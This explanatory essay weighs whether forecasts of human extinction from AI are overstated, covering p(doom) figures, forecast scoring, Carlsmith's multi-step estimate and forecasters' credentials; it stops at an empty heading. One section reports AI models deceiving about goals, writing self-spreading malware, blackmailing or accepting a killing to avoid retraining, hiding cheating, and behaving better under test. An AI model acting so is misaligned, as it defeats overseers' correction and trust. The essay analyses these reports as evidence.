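# Are Alarming Forecasts of AI Risk Overstated, and Do Their Authors' Credentials Matter?

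## What do alarming AI forecasts claim, and who makes them?

Alarming forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions that the chance of AI wiping out humanity, or permanently taking control from it, is high enough to warrant drastic action such as an international halt to development. The people who make them worry mainly about superintelligence, which is AI that substantially surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The leading AI companies aim to build machines that can do anything a human can do, and many forecasters expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

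A small group of writers and researchers has made this case since the early 2000s. Its centre is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The concern reached the mainstream of the field in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists.

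The argument intensified again in September 2026. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces the new warnings to the researcher Jacob Coxon's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic, which prompted a colleague there to publish his own estimate of the chance of extinction. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most capable systems. Someone can hold that policy preference while thinking extinction very unlikely.

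Critics say the estimates are too high, impossible to check, or based on poor models. Some call the forecasters alarmists, and some add that several of the best-known forecasters have no relevant degree or academic post.

### When, whether it escapes, and whether everyone dies

Talk of AI "doom" conflates three claims: that AI will reach a certain level of ability by a certain date, that AI at that level will escape human control, and that everyone will then die. Someone can accept the first claim without the other two, or the second without the third. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes six events whose dates people try to predict, including an AI gaining a particular capability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the physical death of every human.

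A timeline forecast predicts when AI will gain a particular ability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November 2026 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz, responding to the same evidence, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

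The milestone matters because AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement, a feedback loop that forecasters call an intelligence explosion. No one knows how fast the loop would run. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the best-known timeline scenario, calls this one of the biggest gaps in his own model. He says the loop could fizzle out for lack of computing power, or progress could "go vertical".

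None of these figures is a probability of harm. For example, Alexander's own scenario, which he summarised in *Introducing AI 2027* in April 2025, has two possible endings. In both, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. If the AI has the wrong goals, it could move against humans as early as 2030. If its developers succeed in giving it the right ones, a few dozen technology magnates and officials end up with most of the power, and humanity begins to colonise space.

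Whether AI would escape control depends largely on how developers make it. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow these systems more than they craft them, and so get behaviour that nobody asked for. Getting an AI to reliably pursue what its developers intend is called the alignment problem. MIRI's full argument has four steps: AI progress will not stop at the human level; a superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals; those goals will very likely be the wrong ones; and a system that outclasses people in science, economics and war would be lethal to them if its goals were wrong. Critics of the argument differ on which step they reject.

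Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he sees maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that the chance of takeover given superintelligence is at least 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 30%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could accept that 30% and still put the risk for the coming year near zero.

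Some forecasts go beyond AI takeover to human extinction, and these make the headlines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares published their bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on 16 September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year that followed. The book's title is a conditional. MIRI states it more carefully, saying that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This claim includes no date and leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for governments to prevent its construction. If governments did so, everyone would live and the claim could still be true.

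On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a reply to Coxon that people at the company "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate is unconditional and covers the period to about September 2036. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. He is concerned about later systems that improve themselves, for which, he wrote, Anthropic does not yet have an alignment plan.

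Two months later, Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gave a probability of "maybe 20%" within a single year. This is far higher than Hubinger's figure, which comes to about 1% a year if spread evenly, but it covers a much wider range of outcomes. Shlegeris was estimating the chance that "AI misalignment issues prevent you from going about life normally" (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). That includes death, enslavement, and collateral damage from a major war or the release of a biological weapon. A terrible war that AI set off but most people survived would count under his forecast but not under Hubinger's.

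*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives a higher figure for extinction, about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and then as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide whether this happens, but he does not predict when the deaths would occur. He says the 50% is imprecise and reflects fundamental disputes that he thinks nobody will settle in time.

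For AI that escapes control, the three claims fit together as a product:

P(everyone dies by a given date) = P(AI is capable enough by then) × P(it escapes control, if capable) × P(everyone dies by then, if it escapes)

Two people can both estimate the risk at 10% while disagreeing about every factor behind it. One may expect superintelligence next year but think it mostly manageable, while the other may think it unlikely this century but almost certainly fatal if it is built.

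A person's "p(doom)" is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often given without a date or an exact definition. Such a catastrophe could be human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under the lasting rule of machines. A p(doom) should therefore be at least as high as the same person's probability of extinction, and it may be a good deal higher. Two figures from Hinton, both quoted by MIRI, suggest that the wording may matter a lot. He called 10% a reasonable number for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, yet in April 2024 he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%, with no date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, but that phrase could cover many different outcomes.

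Risk estimates also depend on which causes a person counts. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts the ways AI could lead to very bad outcomes into catastrophic misuse by people, loss of control over the AI, and concentration of power. Someone who counts all three will report a higher number than someone who counts only loss of control.

Journalists quickly lose these distinctions. Hubinger's post contains no condition, but Maxwell summarised it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". Katelyn Jetelina's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026) reports one researcher's estimate of an "over 10%" chance that mankind will be gone by 2030. The number seems to come from Hubinger and the date from Coxon, who had written of "the end of the decade". In November, Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026) credited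 Christiano with the 20% sentence that Wennerberg, five days earlier, had quoted from Shlegeris's post. It therefore helps to find the original sentence before deciding whether a forecast is absurd.

### The people and their training

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 and has written about the dangers of superintelligence for most of the time since. He is self-taught and did not attend high school or university. Soares worked as a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI.

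The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, produced the *AI 2027* scenario. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a graduate student in philosophy and later a governance researcher at OpenAI, where he worked on scenario planning. He reported on the AI Futures Project blog that he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Of his co-authors, Eli Lifland is a superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accuracy on short-run forecasting questions. Thomas Larsen had run the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers, and Romeo Dean had helped lead an AI safety group for students at Harvard. Alexander, a psychiatrist by training, helped with the writing and publicity and takes no credit for the forecast.

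Hinton and Bengio have the most distinguished scientific careers of those making alarming forecasts. Hinton holds a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh, taught for decades at the University of Toronto and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, who rejects their fears.

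The critics include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist with a doctorate from MIT who is an emeritus professor at New York University and founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought. He mostly disputes the later steps of the argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he grants that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how it would annihilate the whole species. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Sayash Kapoor did his doctoral research with him. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University with a doctorate from Harvard, criticizes how scholars estimate existential risks.

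The Forecasting Research Institute, which belongs to neither camp, collects predictions from superforecasters and specialists on the same questions so that researchers can compare them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, helped found it.

### Credentials and scores

"Credentials" can mean several things in this dispute: a degree, an academic post, peer-reviewed publications, technical work on AI systems, or a scored forecasting record. Someone can have one of these without the others. Yudkowsky has no degree. Christiano and Irving have spent years doing technical work inside organisations that build or test AI. The main reason to listen to Lifland is his forecasting record, and neither Hinton's Nobel Prize nor Marcus's professorship is a substitute for one. The complaint that alarmed forecasters lack credentials is therefore true of some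 and clearly false of others, and its strength depends on which credential the critic means.

A forecasting record is the only item on that list that measures predictions directly, and researchers judge it in two main ways. The first is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance each, about one in ten happens. The second is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average it over many questions, and lower is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. If one of ten events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance averages 0.09, and one who gave each 50% averages 0.25.

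For the forecasts in dispute, readers have to answer two questions. Are they too high? And does it matter who makes them?

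## Can a probability of human extinction from AI be checked?

A reader needs something to compare a forecast with before calling it too high. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo his calculation. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that p(doom), the estimated probability of human extinction from AI, can't be checked in this way.

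Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no estimate of extinction from AI rests on a comparable method. They object to using these estimates in public policy because, they say, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a number alone is not one. They do not object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, or to academics and companies making such forecasts. They know of only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: counting past cases, deriving the answer from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

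### Frequencies, models and judgement

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the group by age and type of car. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and for car accidents the choice of class might change the estimate by 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which in 2015 could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate whether developers can build superintelligence or will lose control of it, the source of most of the uncertainty.

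Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a matter of degree, and past cases do help more with some factors in an extinction forecast than with others. They think that people can forecast AI milestones, and that someone who has done it well before will probably do it well again, though they add that many milestones, such as exam scores, reveal little about effects in the world. So a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability can be backed by a track record. But the objection applies almost fully to the chance that a superintelligence escapes and the chance that everyone then dies, because nobody has observed a case in which one escaped or failed to.

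Models can estimate risk better than frequencies can where the physics is well understood. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests, plus some physics, give the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. Together these yield a probability for a catastrophe that no human has seen. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power a human-level system would need, based on the assumption that it must match the brain and a guess at how much computing the brain does. Those assumptions are far shakier than the asteroid ones, and the estimate leaves out loss of control.

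A model that includes human extinction is easy to write down. Suppose a catastrophe requires five separate things to go wrong. If each has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. No data can show whether the chance of a step such as "the developers fail to notice that the AI has the wrong goals" is 50% or 80%, so the answer still rests on guesses about each of the five steps.

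The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament in which estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ranged from 12% among the more worried AI experts to almost zero among the less worried superforecasters, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons contained no quantitative models of what powerful AI would do, and some were fanciful, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

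A spread that wide means that many of the forecasters are badly wrong, but it does not show which ones, or that everyone's reasons are equally poor. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's. That is hard to reconcile with their own remark that people often cannot put their intuitive reasoning into words, because forecasters may then have better reasons than the ones they wrote down.

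They also suspect that the guesses lean high because of who makes them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which also gives them reason to fear that it will change the world for the worse. They write that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community. Forecasters also overlap heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about extinction. If a group of forecasters always favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal the bias, but no series of outcomes can reveal a similar bias in forecasts of extinction.

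The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how large its effect is. It can also bias estimates downward, because people who think a technology may kill everyone are less likely to take a job building it, and those who do take the job have a financial stake in its being safe. In a note, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these reasons less persuasive and set them aside because, they argue, people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That rule may determine who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

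### Scoring a forecast of something that happens once

A forecaster who cannot explain a number can still offer a track record. Suppose forecaster A gives a 1% chance, and forecaster B a 10% chance, to each of a long run of independent events, and none of them happens. A gave each non-event a probability of 0.99 and B gave it 0.90, so each one shifts the odds in A's favour by a factor of

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

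A reader who starts with no preference might want odds of 20 to 1 before trusting A over B. That takes 32 non-events in a row, since 1.1³¹ is about 19 and 1.1³² is about 21. A single event would divide those odds by ten, because B gave it ten times the probability that A did, and A would need about 24 more non-events to recover.

Human extinction can happen only once, so its probability cannot be checked against repeated trials. Hubinger's figure for the decade to September 2036, taken as exactly 10%, can be compared with a sceptic's 1%. If humanity survives the decade, a neutral reader who starts at even odds should favour the sceptic by 1.1 to 1, which raises the sceptic's chance of being right only from 50% to about 52%. Extinction would favour Hubinger by ten to one, but nobody would be left to record it. Living people can observe only survival, which counts against the higher figure,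 and the long list of failed doomsday predictions consists entirely of such outcomes.

Conditional forecasts such as MIRI's are even harder to check, because they are never tested if nobody builds superintelligence. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises the related problem that AI risk has no clear baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of a hit if nobody does anything. With AI, people create the hazard and try to make it controllable as part of the same work. If a warning leads to precautions and nothing bad happens, the forecaster and the sceptic can both claim to have been right.

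Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters could not prove their skill on other rare events either. In their thought experiment, forecaster F states the true probability of every event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G would take on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score. It would take on the order of a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

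Those numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs their small difference in skill, and because only one question in a hundred falls in the range where the two differ. If they answered the same questions, their shared luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Asking only about rare events would reduce the number further. If one forecaster gives 1% and another gives one in a million to each of a series of independent events, about 300 non-events in a row would put the odds at 20 to 1 for the lower figure. Writing 300 good questions about unlikely events would take a lot of work, but it is feasible.

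So one could test whether a person exaggerates small risks in general. The result might not carry over to AI, though, and here Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument. They imagine someone with a superb record of predicting elections who announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record should not persuade anyone, because predicting elections is nothing like predicting aliens.

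Researchers have tried to avoid the long wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. It did as well as ordinary scoring in some trials, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters asked about extinction would start from the last published median and adjust it slightly, so their estimates would converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

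### What should happen before the catastrophe?

A theory that predicts human extinction from AI might also make earlier predictions that can be checked, even if nobody can score the extinction forecast itself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no such predictions. All three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world. They ask for predictions about earlier systems that could turn out false, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. According to them, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that the theory had always been compatible with both.

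Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AIs strange drives that produce helpful behaviour only under ordinary conditions. They present evidence for this in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with odd drives and one that wants to help will both be helpful in typical conversations, so they look for differences in edge cases. They cite an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models acted out a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update. One user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologised when caught, and went back to cheating in ways that were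 harder to spot.

How far these test results should change anyone's mind depends on how much more probable one theory made them than another. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their alien-drives theory with the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, and the tests do count against that view. Barnett and colleagues propose a different rival, that AIs pick up human drives from human writing. This could also explain the results, since people lie, cheat and blackmail too. As a purely hypothetical example, suppose the alien-drives theory gave an 80% chance of tests finding such behaviour, the human-drives theory 60%, and the easy-to-make-nice theory 10%. Finding it would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 8 to 1, but over human drives by only about 1.3 to 1.

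Later reports about the blackmail fit the human rival rather well. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now attributes it mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. A model that copies such text may still be dangerous, but it learned the behavior from people. Anthropic's researchers also chose the scenario for effect. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team who said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it gives little idea of how often the model would try it elsewhere.

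Cheating is weaker evidence still, because researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay cites a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone familiar with the field could have predicted more cheating, whatever they thought about extinction.

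Stranger behaviour distinguishes the theories better. In *Mechanize Work’s essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a line-by-line reply, S.K. cites GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. Some Claude models also show a fascination with spirals. Few people are like this, and S.K. says that nobody has a good explanation. But if no one predicted this particular behaviour, it supports only the loose claim that AIs will be odd, and an interest in spirals is very different from wanting resources that humans need to live.

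The dispute over human and alien drives may not matter much for extinction. S.K. observes that human drives did not keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. A forum commenter would expect a high risk of disaster from a single superintelligent human, simply because that person's wishes would probably be selfish.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, although they say the theory would most naturally predict such plotting. S.K. answers that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. That answer is fair, but if weak AIs behave well whether or not their drives are alien, their good behaviour isn't evidence for or against the theory.

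Anyone who becomes more confident that AIs have alien drives when a test finds blackmail has to become less confident when a test finds none. On the illustrative figures above, someone evenly split between alien and human drives would go up to 57% for alien drives after a test finds misbehaviour, and down to 33% after a clean result. In practice a clean result should move people less than this, because AIs can probably tell when researchers are testing them, as S.K. says, and may behave better because of it.

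Yudkowsky and Soares explain the shortage of early tests by arguing that alignment has to work across a gap. Before the gap, AI is too weak to kill everyone, and engineers can try out their ideas. After it, AI would succeed if it tried, so the ideas have to be right already. If Yudkowsky and Soares are correct, the decisive evidence will arrive too late for anyone to use. They don't claim to know how extinction would happen. In *Resources for Part II*, also in the supplement, they say that the extinction story in their book "isn't a prediction". It is possible to know an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. For example, a strong chess program will beat a novice with moves that nobody can foresee. But people are confident about chess because they have seen how a great many games end, and no one has yet seen what happens once AI is able to kill everyone.

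Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a gap. They expect a long middle period in which AIs resemble Microsoft today, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. People could observe in time whether this middle period exists. If it does, there should be partial losses of control that people recover from, and their fixes should keep working in later, more capable systems. If the fixes kept failing as AI grew stronger, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Both sides would have to attach numbers and dates to these outcomes beforehand for their forecasts to be scored.

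Two commenters on the forum considered betting instead. Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if it happens, so the sceptic has to pay first and be repaid later if humanity survives. Nine years of investment growth at 7.5% would multiply the stake by 1.92, and the sceptic guessed a 25% chance that the other party would never pay. The bet would therefore have to return at least 1.92 ÷ 0.75 = 2.56 times the stake. Adding a 10% chance of extinction would raise this only to 2.84. The terms of such a bet depend more on how much two strangers trust each other than on their views about AI.

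### Uncertainty cuts both ways

Even if the critics are right that nobody can justify a figure, the true figure might not be small. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader, commenting under their essay, asks how they can be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. Saying that a policy raises a risk requires knowing something about the risk. The objection is weaker against their more cautious position, that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. But the same reader asks why the policies should not also have to do some good if the danger is high.

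Barnett and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They compare the fear of a secretly hostile AI to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies means to poison the office. That suspicion is silly because so many people have brought cookies to work and so few have poisoned anyone, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we have no such frequency for superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues also appeal to cars, planes and electricity, which people made safer by finding and fixing faults. These examples have the same problem, because past cases cannot prove AI safe if it is too unusual for them to prove it dangerous.

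Uncertainty can raise a probability estimate. If a reader cannot choose between 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% and gives each the same weight, the probability they should state is the average, about 2.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this effect as a source of inflated estimates, since the middle of the range is nearer 0.3%. But for a single event, the average is the probability that follows from the reader's doubts. The average is weak because it depends on which values the reader includes. Adding Irving's 50% raises it to about 12%, adding 0.001% instead lowers it to 2.2%, and no evidence settles which list is right.

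Weak evidence is most damaging to near-certain claims, because evidence that cannot distinguish 1% from 10% cannot support them. One of the forum's commenters, for example, put the chance that a single AI will hold more power than everyone else combined within ten years below 0.001%, and conceded that the bound was "just a guess". Yudkowsky and Soares also make a near-certain claim when they call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones.

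## Why do critics think the estimated risk is too high?

If nobody can check an estimated probability of extinction from AI, critics who call it too high need other grounds for saying so. Their oldest argument is that people have predicted global catastrophe for centuries and have usually been wrong.

### The record of earlier alarms

In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI forecasts with two famous books about population. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) backed similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. According to Recht, these forecasters saw something growing exponentially, assumed it would keep growing, and predicted disaster. He thinks AI forecasters do the same with machine intelligence, and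 that charts and simulations give such work an "illusory objectivity".

Ehrlich's forecast failed badly. Food production grew faster than population in the 1970s, largely because of new high-yielding wheat and rice. Ehrlich was a professor of biology at Stanford, so anyone who cites his book against Yudkowsky has to concede that professors can also make bad forecasts of doom.

*The Limits to Growth* is a weaker example because its deadline has not passed. It forecast that, if trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072. Recht also cites climate activists, though with more sympathy. Some of the disasters they warned of have not happened, but the planet has warmed, as their central forecast said it would.

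If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to count it, so only the failed ones can be counted. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich, because the world famine he predicted would have left plenty of witnesses. The fairer comparison is with warnings of disasters that people survive, and the record of those warnings is mixed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares cite leaded petrol and Chornobyl, two dangers that people minimised or ignored. He counters with Malthus's predicted population catastrophe and the Y2K computer bug, but grants that someone who habitually predicts doom can still be right.

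The Y2K warnings may not have been mistaken in the way Malthus's were, because programmers spent years correcting the dates in old software before 1 January 2000, and their repairs may be why so little went wrong. The ozone layer is a clearer case of a warning that helped to prevent what it predicted. Chemists warned of the damage in 1974, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer is now recovering. Ehrlich can't take similar credit for averting the famines he predicted, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting high-yield wheat when his book came out.

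Even if most past warnings of catastrophe were wrong, the risk from AI wouldn't be zero. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty serious warnings of global catastrophe had come true. A reader who knew nothing else about AI would then put the risk at 5%, which is half of Hubinger's figure but still alarming for an event of this size. The history of false alarms is a good reason to distrust forecasts of near-certain death, but a much weaker reason to distrust a forecast of a few per cent.

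Recht also argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors, so their predictions double as performance targets for companies receiving trillions of dollars. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts". If he is right, forecasters deserve less credit for insight when they correctly predict what the companies will build next. But this also undermines the comparison with Ehrlich, who had no industry working to make his predictions come true. A plan backed by trillions of dollars is more likely to happen than an extrapolated trend, and Recht himself says that the technologists' desires are what should scare people.

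### Multiplying the steps

An argument with many steps can fail at any one of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will seek power, escape control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He split the argument into explicit steps and gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier steps have already happened.

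| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
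| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that skip a step. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He wrote the report to explain why he was worried, but the table also shows why a critic might be less worried, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives one chance in twenty even though none of them looks far-fetched.

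The total is very sensitive to its inputs. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Two readers who differ by no more than twenty points on any step can therefore reach totals that differ more than sixfold. When Carlsmith used his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

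AI progress has made the first two steps look much safer than they did in 2021. Companies already sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, and 2070 is still more than forty years away. A reader who treats both steps as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%, double the original estimate. The third step may need to rise as well. In defending his 40%, Carlsmith remarked that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress on alignment, and developers who build such systems this decade will have had far less.

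Yudkowsky objects to the whole method. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia he helped to found, illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Trump won the nomination.

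One upset doesn't prove that 2% was the wrong figure in August, as the Arbital article concedes. Silver more likely misjudged the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, he was plainly a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so Silver should have given him better odds at the fifth and sixth.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI is either hard or easy to control, with even odds. If it is hard, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before any step has happened, each has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five chances gives about 3%. The correct answer is about 30%, because the steps tend to happen together or not at all. Someone who estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had happened would put the first at 50%, the second at 82% and the rest at around 90%, since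 every failure of control is evidence that control is hard.

The multiplication is therefore valid, but people misjudge the probabilities they multiply. They find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had already happened. They also avoid very high probabilities, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower total, and a motivated sceptic can always add another. And they forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. The first problem could affect Carlsmith's fifth step, which assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, after smaller accidents that people failed to heed. A reader who thinks such a world would probably keep failing might put this step at 60% instead of 40%, which would raise the total from 5% to nearly 8%.

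Carlsmith tried to guard against this objection. He rewrote the argument in three steps, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rephrased it as a series of ways humanity would be fine. As he acknowledged, these checks aren't independent, because he had grown used to the six original figures. But he also pointed out that using fewer steps, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

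Forecasters can just as easily do the opposite and inflate an estimate by listing many routes to catastrophe. Someone who gives each of ten independent routes a cautious 5% chance arrives at a total risk of about 40%. Nobody has shown which of these habits has distorted published estimates more.

The more premises an argument needs, the harder it is to be nearly certain of its conclusion. MIRI presents its case in four steps. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Argument, counts five premises, two of which the book hardly defends. If each of five premises is 90% likely given the others, the conclusion is 59% likely. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a reader would have to be about 99% sure of every premise. Yudkowsky could reply that refusing to give such high probabilities is the bias he complains about. That reply is fair when the evidence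 for a premise is overwhelming, but critics deny that it is for any of these.

### Could AI kill everyone?

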